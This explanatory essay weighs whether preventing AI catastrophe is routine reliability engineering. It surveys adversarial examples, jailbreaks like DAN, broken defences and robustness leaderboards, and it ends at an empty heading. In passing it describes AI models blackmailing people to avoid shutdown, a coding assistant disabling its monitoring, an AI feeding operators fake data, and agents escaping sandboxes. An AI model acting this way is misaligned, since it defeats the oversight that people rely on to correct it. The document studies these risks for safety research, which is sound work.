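# Adversarial robustness and whether avoiding AI catastrophe is ordinary engineering

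## What is in dispute: average performance and catastrophic failure

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what their makers intend. Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep working when someone searches for inputs that will break it. Both subjects raise the question of whether engineers who can train a system to do well on nearly everything it meets can also make sure it never fails in a way nobody could repair. It is also unclear whether that would take new science or only the patient engineering that makes lifts and aircraft dependable.

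Some researchers expect reliability engineering to be enough to avoid AI catastrophe, since never doing anything disastrous is a much weaker requirement than always doing the right thing. Others doubt this, pointing to the long and mostly unsuccessful effort to stop image classifiers and chatbots from failing under attack. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, raises the possibility that systems' performance on the worst input they could meet (worst-case robustness) will keep lagging behind their performance on typical inputs (average-case performance).

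### The low-stakes setting

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out the distinction behind this dispute in 2021. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. In a film recommendation service, for example, a few bad suggestions do almost no harm, and next week's model can be trained on them. Christiano puts everything outside this setting under the heading of handling catastrophes. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, draw the same line between a regime in which no single action is catastrophic and one in which catastrophically bad outcomes are possible. A high-stakes failure is therefore one or a few actions whose harm later retraining cannot undo.

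Low stakes are a demanding condition on the world the system works in. They require that no AI system can corrupt its own training quickly or seize resources from people, and that if one tries, its operators have time to retrain it before anything irreversible happens.

In the low-stakes setting, distributional shift, where a system's inputs come to differ from the ones it trained on, is no longer a large worry. The system may do badly for a while, but it recovers once the new cases are added to its training data, so nobody has to foresee the tricky ones. The remaining problem is to find a good training objective, a score that rewards the right behaviour on the cases that actually come up.

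Christiano states this mathematically. The system makes T decisions in a row. Let U[t](y) be the expected utility, roughly how well things will go on average, if the system outputs y at decision t and behaves as an aligned system would from then on. Let ρ be the largest difference in U between two outputs at any one decision, which is the most that one bad decision can reduce expected utility. Let k be the latency, the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from a given one. The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would have achieved, where the O hides a constant factor.

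In the argument for the goal, the total shortfall splits into one piece per decision because U[t] assumes good behaviour after decision t. Each piece is the utility of the aligned output minus the utility of the system's actual output, and training on each decision can shrink it. The √T comes from the theory of online learning, which studies learners that update as their data arrive. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the loss per decision, ρk/√T, falls as the system makes more decisions.

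If ρ = 1, k = 100 and the hidden constant is 1, the bound on total loss after a million decisions is 100,000, or 0.1 per decision. After a hundred million decisions it is a million, or 0.01 per decision, so use and retraining alone have made the bound on average loss ten times lower.

If ρ, the largest loss a single act can cause, is a billion, the bound on total loss over a hundred million decisions is 10¹⁵, or ten million per decision, which is too weak to be useful. Bringing it back to 0.1 per decision would take 10²⁴ decisions. Even that would not help, because a low average can still include catastrophic mistakes. Dividing the bound on total loss by ρ shows that it allows k√T mistakes of the worst possible size, or a million in a hundred million decisions. That many mistakes are a nuisance if each causes a loss of 1, but if each causes a loss of a billion, there may be no recovering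 from the first. Christiano himself says the bound is meaningful only if ρk, the damage that systems can do before retraining catches up, is small compared with everything at stake.

The mathematics is also weaker than it looks. The √T bound is proved for convex losses, where the error surface is shaped like a single bowl, so moving downhill always leads to the bottom. Neural networks do not have convex losses, and for them Christiano offers an argument instead of a proof. He argues that whatever keeps training from finding the best network should hold back an aligned system and an unaligned one about equally, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. The experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this, and he said he would change his mind if the evidence went the other way. Nobody can compute U[t] exactly, either, because a decision's value may not be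 clear for years.

A "low-stakes" setting can still be unsafe. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that every big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. That world could still go badly wrong if people understood none of the pieces. This would be a failure of the objective, though, and the dispute over catastrophes is about what can go wrong even when the objective is good.

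### Why catastrophes are harder to state

Christiano started with low stakes partly because, he wrote, researchers knew how to define that half of the problem but did not quite know how to formulate catastrophes. He also expected the work on objectives to be useful later, since a good objective probably requires some way of knowing what the model knows, and that would help against a model that behaves treacherously.

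Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are not willing to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. The proposal relies on a judge who can look at any record of observations and actions, real or invented, and decide whether it is catastrophic. The system can consult the judge during training but not in operation, when there is no time. With unlimited consultations, the solution is almost trivial. Developers could run the system in every possible environment, penalise each catastrophe, retrain, and repeat until none occurs, and a competent learner would eventually reach that point. But the search through every possible environment grows exponentially.

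Finding an adequate judge is also difficult. A person may be able to judge a weak system, but a powerful one might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive, so the judge has to be more competent than the system it evaluates. A reader's comment under the piece raises a problem with Christiano's assumption that some policy avoids catastrophe in every environment. If the judge looks only at outcomes, some environment will always produce a terrible one however the system acts, so no policy passes. The judge must therefore assess decisions as well as results.

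Other formulations make similar assumptions. *Online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes* bounds the regret, or shortfall against a better policy, of a learner that must avoid catastrophes. But it assumes the learner has estimates of how often to check for danger that are too high, but not by too much. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines a behaviour as catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world, such as an AI engineering assistant suggesting a doomsday device. It then assumes that developers have a detector that will probably flag every catastrophe, and that they can build a helpful assistant that never sets it off. These definitions therefore depend on a person or system that can recognize a catastrophe when shown one.

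### Attacks, defences and kinds of failure

An adversarial example is an input chosen by search to make a model fail, often close to one the model handles correctly. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a hardly perceptible change to an image, found by maximising a network's prediction error, could make the network misclassify it. The usual illustration, reproduced in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), is a picture of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after a change nobody would notice. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also uses a panda to explain the idea.

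Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that tiny changes can have a large effect because they add up across many inputs. Suppose a unit multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds the results, and the average size of a weight is m. If every input shifts by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum rises by εmn. With ε at 0.007, m at 0.01 and 100,000 inputs, it rises by 7, though no single input has visibly changed.

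A threat model specifies what an attacker may change, what they know and how much computation they may use. For example, the attacker may alter each pixel by at most ε, knows every weight in the network, and has an hour of computing time. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, because a network that withstands small pixel changes may still fail if the attacker rotates the picture.

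A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce what its makers trained it to refuse. DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a widely shared jailbreak, told a chatbot to play a character without rules. In SecurityWeek's coverage of the taxonomy, a researcher praised it for including this real-world case. A universal jailbreak works across many requests, so the attacker doesn't need a new one for each.

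Adversarial training is the obvious reply: search for inputs on which the model fails, and train it on them. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

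Here x is an input and y its correct label, both drawn at random from the data distribution D, and 𝔼 is the average over such draws. L is the loss, a number that is large when the model is badly wrong. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to x, chosen from S, the set of perturbations the threat model allows. The inner maximum is the attacker's choice of the most damaging δ, and the outer minimum is the defender's training of the model to reduce the resulting loss. If the loss stays small for every δ in S, no permitted attack works.

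Covering every perturbation in S is hard because, for a deep network, the trainer has to approximate the inner maximum. The trainer usually does this by taking many small steps in the direction that raises the loss, moving back into S whenever a step leaves it. Mądry and colleagues restarted this search from 100,000 random points for each of several images and found maxima with very similar loss values. They took this as evidence that the search comes close to the worst case, but allowed that isolated higher maxima might exist. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used a cruder version of adversarial training on a network that reads handwritten digits. The network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples without adversarial training and 17.9% with it. After adversarial training, its average confidence on the examples it still got wrong was 81.4%.

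The formula is also far from describing the problem of catastrophes. It takes the worst case only within S, close to each example, and then averages over the examples, whereas a catastrophe could come from any input. Daniel Ziegler, who led the adversarial training team at Redwood Research, discusses a similar difference in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. He contrasts the academic threat model of imperceptible changes with his own concern, a particular behaviour that must never appear on any input. He also wants far higher reliability than the 50% robustness that academic benchmarks might report, and he measures it in nines (99.9% is three nines). His target is easier in one respect, because only one kind of behaviour counts as failure, and ordinary misclassifications, such as calling a panda a gibbon, do not.

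In 2018, Christiano drew a related distinction between benign and malign failures. In a benign failure, the system performs poorly because it meets something new that it cannot handle. A delivery robot that stops dead before an unfamiliar road sign has failed benignly, even if it causes an accident. In a malign failure, the system competently pursues an aim nobody intended, as when a coding assistant quietly disables the monitoring that would have caught it and then carries on with a plan of its own. The panda misclassification is clearly benign. Jailbreaks are harder to classify, because the model may be very competent while it helps the attacker. Christiano counts failures that serve an outside attacker as benign because they do not systematically favour the AI's own aims over human ones. He thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case, and hoped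 instead to eliminate malign ones. He admits that the line is not always clear. An ordinary mistake can lead to malign harm if a system guesses human preferences slightly wrong and then searches hard for the best way to satisfy its guess.

### What would count as ordinary engineering

"Ordinary engineering" can mean almost anything, so it needs a test. The one below is a working criterion and comes from neither side. A kind of failure is a matter for ordinary engineering if four things are true of it:

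1. Engineers can specify the failure. Everyone can agree on whether a bridge has collapsed.
2. They can measure it before deployment. They can load a beam until it breaks, and learn the breaking point before anyone drives across.
3. Effort reduces it predictably. Thicker steel carries more, by an amount that the designer can work out beforehand.
4. Margins or redundancy cover the rest. The designer builds for several times the expected load, or hangs the deck from more cables than it needs.

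These conditions don't require perfection, and aviation meets them even though aircraft sometimes crash. But they are stricter than they seem when failures must be very rare. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses, testers need about three million trials without a failure, and the trials must resemble later use. They no longer do if an attacker searches for inputs that cause failures, or if the system would behave differently after testing. Redundancy helps when backups seldom fail for the same reason, as with spare cables, but a thousand copies of one model share their weights and can all fail on the same input.

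A failure that does not meet all four conditions might still be avoidable, but the success of bridges and aircraft would be a poor reason to expect that it will be avoided.

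## The view that avoiding catastrophe is tractable reliability work

Several researchers think that engineers can prevent AI catastrophes, but they have different methods in mind. Paul Christiano and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have argued that training might make a model extremely unlikely to do anything disastrous. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, favours a different design of AI with safety built in. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rely mostly on controls around the model. Some researchers at AI companies expect to succeed by fixing each model's faults in the next one. Evidence against one of these views may not count against the others.

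### Why avoidance might be easy

Christiano's argument starts from a low minimum standard he calls acceptability, under which a system may be mistaken or useless but must never behave catastrophically. A network with random weights already meets this standard because it produces only gibberish. Most of a network's capacity goes to being useful, and avoiding harm may take very little of it. In 2018 Christiano suggested that when safe behaviour is this easy and useful behaviour is hard, checking for safety might not add much to the cost of training.

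The catastrophes that most worried Redwood's researchers take a great deal of skill and don't happen by accident. For example, an AI might hack into the data centre it runs in, feed the operators fake data so that everything seems fine, and go on to take power away from people. The researchers argued that an AI with the right incentives should find such a "competent catastrophe" easy to avoid, because it only has to not cause one. They called this one of their core reasons for optimism about alignment. An image classifier, by contrast, can only stop mislabelling pandas by getting better at recognising them.

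Redwood's researchers came to this view after an experiment that fell well short of its target. They had trained a model to recognise story continuations in which someone gets injured, and the model could fail simply because it could not follow the story. A bigger model would have made fewer such mistakes, but that would have taught them little about alignment. They proposed to count only injuries that the continuation describes vividly, and to train the model that writes the stories instead of one that judges them. A sufficiently weak writing model would then almost never produce such a description, and a model that did would have to have learned something about how people describe injuries, so it could presumably learn to leave them out. The researchers added that it would be interesting to see whether things worked out that nicely.

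"Easy to avoid" is a claim about ability, though, and a deceptive model, which behaves well in training in order to pursue another aim later, would be able to avoid catastrophe but would not be trying to. The argument therefore depends mostly on the phrase "given the right incentives", and one reader asked Redwood what it meant. The incentives would have to work even in situations that training never reached. Jailbreaks raise a similar difficulty, because an attacker can direct a capable model toward a harmful aim. An AI agent could also cause a disaster without any skill, for example by misreading an instruction and deleting hospital records that it has permission to delete.

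The argument also allows for many false alarms. Christiano wrote that because most inputs are obviously safe, a system can be overcautious about the riskiest ones. If a filter gives each request a danger score and blocks everything above 50%, its designers can lower the limit to 1%. The filter will then annoy some innocent users but catch many dangerous requests it would otherwise miss. This is much like building a bridge for several times its expected load. But lowering the limit only helps with requests that the filter scores as at least slightly suspicious. A dangerous request with a score of almost zero gets through at any limit users would tolerate, and attackers will look for such requests.

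Someone also has to recognise a developing catastrophe. Christiano proposes running the system through many simulated situations in which it seems to have a chance to kill people and take their resources. If it takes the chance, nobody gets hurt, and the developers can correct it and continue. They may prefer not to train on the examples they find, in case the model learns only to pass those particular tests, but they need to see them to know there is a problem.

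Recognising a bad action after seeing it is easier than foreseeing it. Christiano still wanted the overseer, like the judge in his 2016 proposal, to be more capable than the model. He hoped to achieve this by giving a person the help of many AI assistants, which he calls amplification. He suspected that safety researchers had been so pessimistic about reliability partly because they imagined the model as smarter than the overseer. The plan also depends on the model being unable to tell a simulation from the real thing, or at least not acting on the difference.

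If all of this holds, developers mainly have to search for the situations in which a model would do something terrible, and find them before the model encounters them in deployment.

### Large departments and many nines

In the ideal world Christiano described in 2021, every company training very large models would have a big "adversarial evaluation department" that tried extremely hard to make the company's models cause harm, undermine safety measures or hide what they can do. The staff could invent implausible situations and switch off the safeguards that would normally stop bad behaviour. Other people would test the department by inventing critical problems and checking whether its methods caught them. The work would start while models were still fairly harmless, so that experienced teams already existed when the danger grew.

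He thought this was achievable. When asked whether it could happen within ten years, he said that teams of twenty or more full-time staff at leading laboratories were pretty realistic, and much larger ones too if the work proved useful. He would be extremely optimistic about getting it done if this were all that anyone had to do, but he did not think such departments would be enough on their own. The most likely way for them to fail, he wrote, was that a deceptive model would be a lot smarter than its testers and cause trouble too subtle for them to notice.

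Christiano, who had proposed Redwood's injury project and sat on Redwood's board, warned readers that he might be biased in the project's favour. He said it aimed for as many nines of reliability as possible in catching injuries, something like 10 to 30, and would accept plenty of false alarms in return. He wanted enough nines that a model would probably never fail catastrophically, even if it ran on many times more examples than it had trained on and the inputs changed in an unlucky way.

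So many nines could matter for a service that handles a billion requests a day, any of which might cause a catastrophe. With four nines, it would have about 37 million catastrophes a year. With ten nines it would have about 37, and with twelve it would have one every two or three years. Thirty nines is far more than any such service could need if its inputs stayed the same, so the top of Christiano's range is best read as a margin for inputs that change. Nobody could confirm figures like these just by running a model on random samples, and a large part of the adversarial search's purpose is to provide another reason to believe them.

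### Christiano's warning of 2018

Christiano never thought success was assured. In 2018 he wrote that the difficulty of optimising worst-case performance was one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with present methods might turn out to be impossible, if such systems also happened to behave in unfavourable ways. He added that failing to solve this problem would cast serious doubt on whether anyone could build aligned machine-learning systems.

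He gave a simple example of how the search could fail, in which finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The tenth takes about 17 minutes, the twenty-fifth a little over a year, and the fortieth about 35,000 years. With a thousand times more computing power, testers would find only about ten more failures. The world is far more complicated than any training procedure, so it will produce kinds of failure that the testers never found. No one knows whether real failures follow this pattern. If they did, the work would fail one test of ordinary engineering, that more effort should reduce failures by a predictable amount. A department of two thousand people might then do only slightly better than one of twenty.

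Christiano's remedies were to give more help to those searching for bad inputs, to look for proofs that none exist, and to look inside the model for signs of how it might fail. All three seemed very difficult to him, but he had not seen a convincing reason why they could not work. One reader replied that even if a well-equipped adversary did find every problem, it would be very hard to *know* that it had. This is a serious objection for anyone deciding whether to release a model, because they would see an adversary that had stopped finding failures whether or not any were left.

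### LeCun's turbojets

LeCun bases his case on the history of engineering rather than on adversarial search. In TIME's 2023 interview *Yann LeCun*, he said that fearing a superintelligence will escape control as soon as someone turns it on is like imagining that someone would build the first transatlantic jet and fill it with a thousand people without testing it. Airliners became very safe, he said, through decades of fine-tuning and careful engineering. Almost anyone can think of hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing one that doesn't takes expertise. When OpenAI set out in 2023 to solve alignment in four years, LeCun objected that engineers don't simply "solve" safety for jets, cars or rockets, but keep refining them.

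This claim is about how AI is made safe, not how much of that work is done. In the same interview he called AI safety a complicated engineering problem that "we haven't even begun to solve", because nobody yet has a good design for a superintelligent system. He proposes hard-wiring objectives into the system so that it cannot produce an output that violates them. He thinks choosing these guardrails would be somewhat like writing laws for people, and less difficult than others suppose. But a guardrail against hurting anyone only works if the system correctly predicts which actions will hurt someone. If a neural network makes that prediction, an unusual situation or an attacker might cause it to be wrong, so the guardrail would have the same problem of worst-case reliability.

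TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error that made flying safe. The aviation industry could learn from those deaths because engineers could still investigate each crash and build a better aircraft. They may not have that chance after a high-stakes failure, so aviation's record offers little guidance on how to handle one.

LeCun answers that such a failure won't come suddenly. In October 2026 he told reporters in Seoul that AI advances gradually in many separate fields, so an all-powerful system cannot appear overnight and take control, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a report for the Korean news site iNews24. He said that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets, and that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. A month earlier in Paris he had called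 language models very limited and no path to humanlike intelligence, as Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reported. Much of his confidence therefore comes from a low opinion of today's systems. Someone who expects language models to become far more capable can accept everything he says about turbojets and still worry.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that incidents like this were "totally preventable". He said the agents did what their makers had asked, but the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". If he is right, better security would have prevented the hack, even without a perfectly robust model. But it would also mean that a leading AI company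 failed to do this ordinary engineering, which is less encouraging.

### Controls around the model

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) makes the fullest case for relying on that sort of engineering. It argues that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. A company can give a system access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit. These measures are already common in cybersecurity and in system safety, the branch of engineering concerned with accidents in complex systems.

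They see only a very limited role for aligning the model itself. Christiano wants a model that people could trust even if it had the opportunity to cause a catastrophe, whereas they want to keep any model from having that opportunity. On their view, a jailbroken model might embarrass its owner but still be unable to do anything terrible, so years of failure to make models robust would matter much less.

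Two of their premises are open to dispute. One is that AI systems will not be meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI, so human overseers can keep up. The other is that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Their evidence for slow adoption includes a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The example supports their claim that hospitals have reason to be careful. It also shows how badly testing before deployment can mislead, even when there is no attacker and the task is fairly simple.

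Narayanan and Kapoor also listed reasons why they might be wrong about accidents. Competition might push companies to deploy AI without adequate control. One company's agent might run almost every consumer device, so that a single error could destroy data on an enormous scale. Or a little-known company might lose control of an agent that escaped and copied itself. They left military AI out of their analysis, and they offered their forecast as the median outcome. A median forecast can be reassuring even when the worst few per cent of outcomes are disastrous, and the question of catastrophe concerns those worst outcomes.

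The two have since tried to correct the impression that they see nothing to worry about, writing in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that their point was not "nothing to see here, move along". In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they admitted that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change. They relied on resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, through measures such as better-defended hospitals and stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They did not expect the transition to be smooth by default, and complained that governments had invested too little in preparing for it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI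 progress, disputes six of their theses, including the claim that control without alignment is sufficient.

### Progress by iteration

The strongest evidence that models themselves are becoming safer comes from the companies that build them. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that alignment increasingly looked solvable. He relied mainly on automated auditing, in which one AI agent invents scenarios to provoke a model into misbehaving and another AI judges the results. This is a modest version of the search that Christiano had imagined. By this measure, Anthropic's September 2025 model was much more aligned than its May models, and its November model was better still.

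Leike was struck by how simple the effective remedies were. Earlier models had often been willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic created training data aimed at this sort of behaviour, and from the September model onwards the rate of such behaviour was "essentially 0". His team also looked at whether models behaved well only because they recognised they were being tested. When the researchers removed some training data that had made the November model suspicious of tests, the model became less suspicious and less misaligned. They concluded that this effect was minor compared with their progress, though Leike could not speak for other companies' models.

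These results are encouraging, but they cover only scenarios that an auditing agent invented, and Leike himself called the method very imperfect. A result of "essentially 0" in such tests falls far short of demonstrating ten nines of reliability. He also said that researchers were still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what today's models do, and that aligning systems they cannot understand remained unsolved. He plans to build an AI that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to work on that harder problem. One reader objected that copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, whereas human science corrects itself because different groups make different ones.

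Adrià Garriga-Alonso went further than Leike. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) reported that he had left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. He argued that developers can fail at alignment many times and still be all right, and he compared this to learning from the collapse of one bridge how to build the next. He thought no new model would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because models are expensive and progress has been smooth. He was in effect predicting that the world will stay close to the low-stakes setting. Extreme reliability would then matter much less, but most of his reasons for optimism depend on that prediction being right.

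### Whether anyone calls the work routine

Garriga-Alonso probably comes closest to calling the work routine, but even he thought everyone would be "in terrible shape" if the people now working on alignment all stopped. LeCun makes his claim conditional on proper safety standards. Narayanan and Kapoor say no breakthrough is necessary, but they ask companies and governments to do a great deal of work. None of them seems to seriously defend the strong claim that preventing catastrophe is a routine job engineers already know how to finish.

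People inside the AI companies are even more guarded. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned but considered the remaining problem hard and unsolved. The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed that models become more aligned as they become more capable, but in Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) he added that the improvement was not keeping up with the rising stakes, and he listed adversarial robustness among the challenges not yet fully solved. In a statement OpenAI published in September 2026, its chief scientist called for "extreme caution" and worried that nobody was prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence.

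Others use the comparison with ordinary engineering to criticize AI companies. According to Transformer, the AI researcher Stuart Russell said in December 2025 that safe AI was possible, but that companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to what people accept from nuclear reactors. He said they would not do so without regulation. In October 2026 David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, said that the industry must copy the layers of safeguards used in aviation and nuclear power. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he cited that summer's incidents, in which AI agents escaped their controlled environments and attacked outside targets, as evidence that companies were not taking safety nearly seriously enough.

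## The view that the record of adversarial examples tells against this

Christiano's plan and LeCun's guardrails both depend on neural networks that work acceptably even on inputs their makers never tried. Since 2013 researchers have worked on a small version of this problem, trying to make an image classifier keep giving the right answer after someone has changed a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Nobody has fully managed it. Critics of the optimistic view think this is a bad sign, because this smaller problem is easier than preventing catastrophes in almost every respect.

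Most of the work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes. The attacker knows everything about the network and may raise or lower each colour value by up to 8/255, about 3% of the full range. Researchers report each network's clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test pictures it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under attack. Engineers can therefore specify the failure and measure it before deployment, as ordinary engineering requires. They have had far more trouble reducing it, or finding safety margins and backups to cover the failures that remain.

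### Why tiny changes work

Goodfellow and colleagues explained that tiny changes add up across many inputs, and the same arithmetic shows how much their direction matters. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, for 32 × 32 pixels with three colours each. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and calls the picture a cat if the total is above zero. Suppose also that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker lowers each input that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises each input that has a negative one. All 3,072 effects then point the same way, and the score falls by

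$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change in the score (its standard deviation) is only

$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.017$$

Both changes look like the same faint grain, but the attacker's change moves the score about 55 times as far. If the picture started with a score of 0.5, the attacker takes it to −0.46 and the classifier no longer labels it a cat. Random noise would have to move the score by 29 standard deviations to change the label, so a tester could add random noise to that picture a billion times without seeing one failure. The ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with resolution, and for a 224 × 224 colour picture it is about 388.

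Deep networks are not linear, but over so small a range they often behave roughly as if they were. In place of the weights, the attacker uses the gradient, which shows for each input which direction raises the loss. Each step of the search that Mądry and colleagues used is then

$$\delta_t = \mathrm{proj}_S\big(\delta_{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L)\big)$$

Here δ is the change to the picture, α is the step size, "sign" keeps only the direction of each component, and the projection trims any change that exceeds 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) take ten such steps for each training picture, and they estimate that each round of adversarial training takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary round.

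The computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many published defences, explained the attack to alignment researchers in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. Training uses the gradient to adjust a network's weights and lower its loss, while an attack uses the gradient to adjust the input and raise the loss. "If you can train your model, you can attack your model," he said. In his example, a network that was 88% confident an image showed a tabby cat became 99% confident that it showed guacamole.

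### Defences that did not last

Some defences hide the gradient without removing the weakness. For example, a classifier might round every pixel value before using it. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so the attacker can't use it to work out how to change the image, but the inputs that fool the classifier still exist. The attacker can find them just by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient.

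Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a single leading conference and found that seven relied on effects like this. It broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, broke thirteen more. This was more worrying because the inventors of these defences had generally tried to test them with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, but had not tried hard enough or had tried the wrong things.

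Researchers responded by standardising the tests. In 2020 Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey and testing tool, reports that they ran it on more than fifty defended models and often found the original claims too high by over ten percentage points. The public leaderboard RobustBench adopted AutoAttack as its standard test. Its organisers noted at the time that there were already over 2,000 papers on the subject and that it was still unclear which approaches worked. RobustBench now gives four defences from 2019 and 2020 a robust accuracy of between 0% and 1.35%, although two of them had appeared at major conferences.

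A standard test doesn't catch everything, though. Carlini showed this with a defence from a top security conference that had 92% clean accuracy. When he ran its inventors' own attack on a sample of pictures, accuracy rose to 100%. An attack is supposed to make a classifier worse, so he reversed the attack's direction by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

A subtler case is MeanSparse, a 2024 add-on that suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals. When its inventors added it to a network with 73.71% robust accuracy, the combination scored 75.28% against AutoAttack. According to RobustBench, an attack tailored to the add-on then lowered this to 73.10%, so the network may have been slightly more robust without it. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, still reports 75.28% for the combination, which he calls the most robust model.

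### The record so far

These are some of the best CIFAR-10 results that RobustBench listed in April 2026, with an undefended network for comparison.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best of 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Best of October 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best of 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
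| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Going from zero to 74% is real progress, especially against an attacker who knows every weight. But the best score rose by about 22 points between 2018 and late 2020, and by only about eight over the next four years. Carlini said the early trend had made him fairly optimistic, because if it had continued in a straight line, the score would have reached about 90% by the time he spoke.

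A reliability of 74% is also very low. It is less than one nine (90%), whereas Christiano hoped for ten nines or more. An attacker who can choose among pictures needs only one that works. If each of ten pictures independently has a 74% chance of resisting attack, the chance that all ten resist is about 5%.

Some newer results are higher, but they have had less outside scrutiny. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, using a different kind of network and their own AutoAttack run. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) claims 76.63% for a network that behaves partly at random. The attack used to test it averages the gradient over 20 random draws, which is a sensible way to test such a defence. But the inventors ran this test themselves, and the history of defences that confuse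 the gradient is a reason to wait for someone else to attack the network before trusting the figure.

Optimists have a better result on ImageNet, a harder collection with a thousand classes and larger pictures. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network with a billion parameters on about a billion images. Its robust accuracy was 71.0%, 11.4 points above the previous record, and its clean accuracy was 83.9%. The attacker could change each value by only 4/255, half as much as on CIFAR-10. But the network also did 13 or 14 points better than its predecessors against kinds of change it had not trained on. This is some evidence that the field had been working on too small a scale. On CIFAR-100, which has pictures as tiny as CIFAR-10's but a hundred classes, the best network on RobustBench reaches only 42.66%.

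Making a classifier robust usually also lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with the best ordinary classifiers for the same tasks and found that the robust models were less accurate on these pictures by an average of 7.7 points in the easiest setting and 29.5 in the hardest. These gaps overstate the effect of robustness, because the best ordinary classifiers often have better designs. When he matched the designs as closely as published figures allowed, the average gaps shrank to between 3.5 and 17.5 points. Only two of the 184 robust models he could match were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a point.

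All of these figures also depend on the attacker keeping to the agreed rules. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. The models did worse than random guessing when measured by their worst result across the attacks. Some of those attacks may have been unreasonably strong, but a real attacker need not use the one the defender prepared for.

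### What a certificate guarantees

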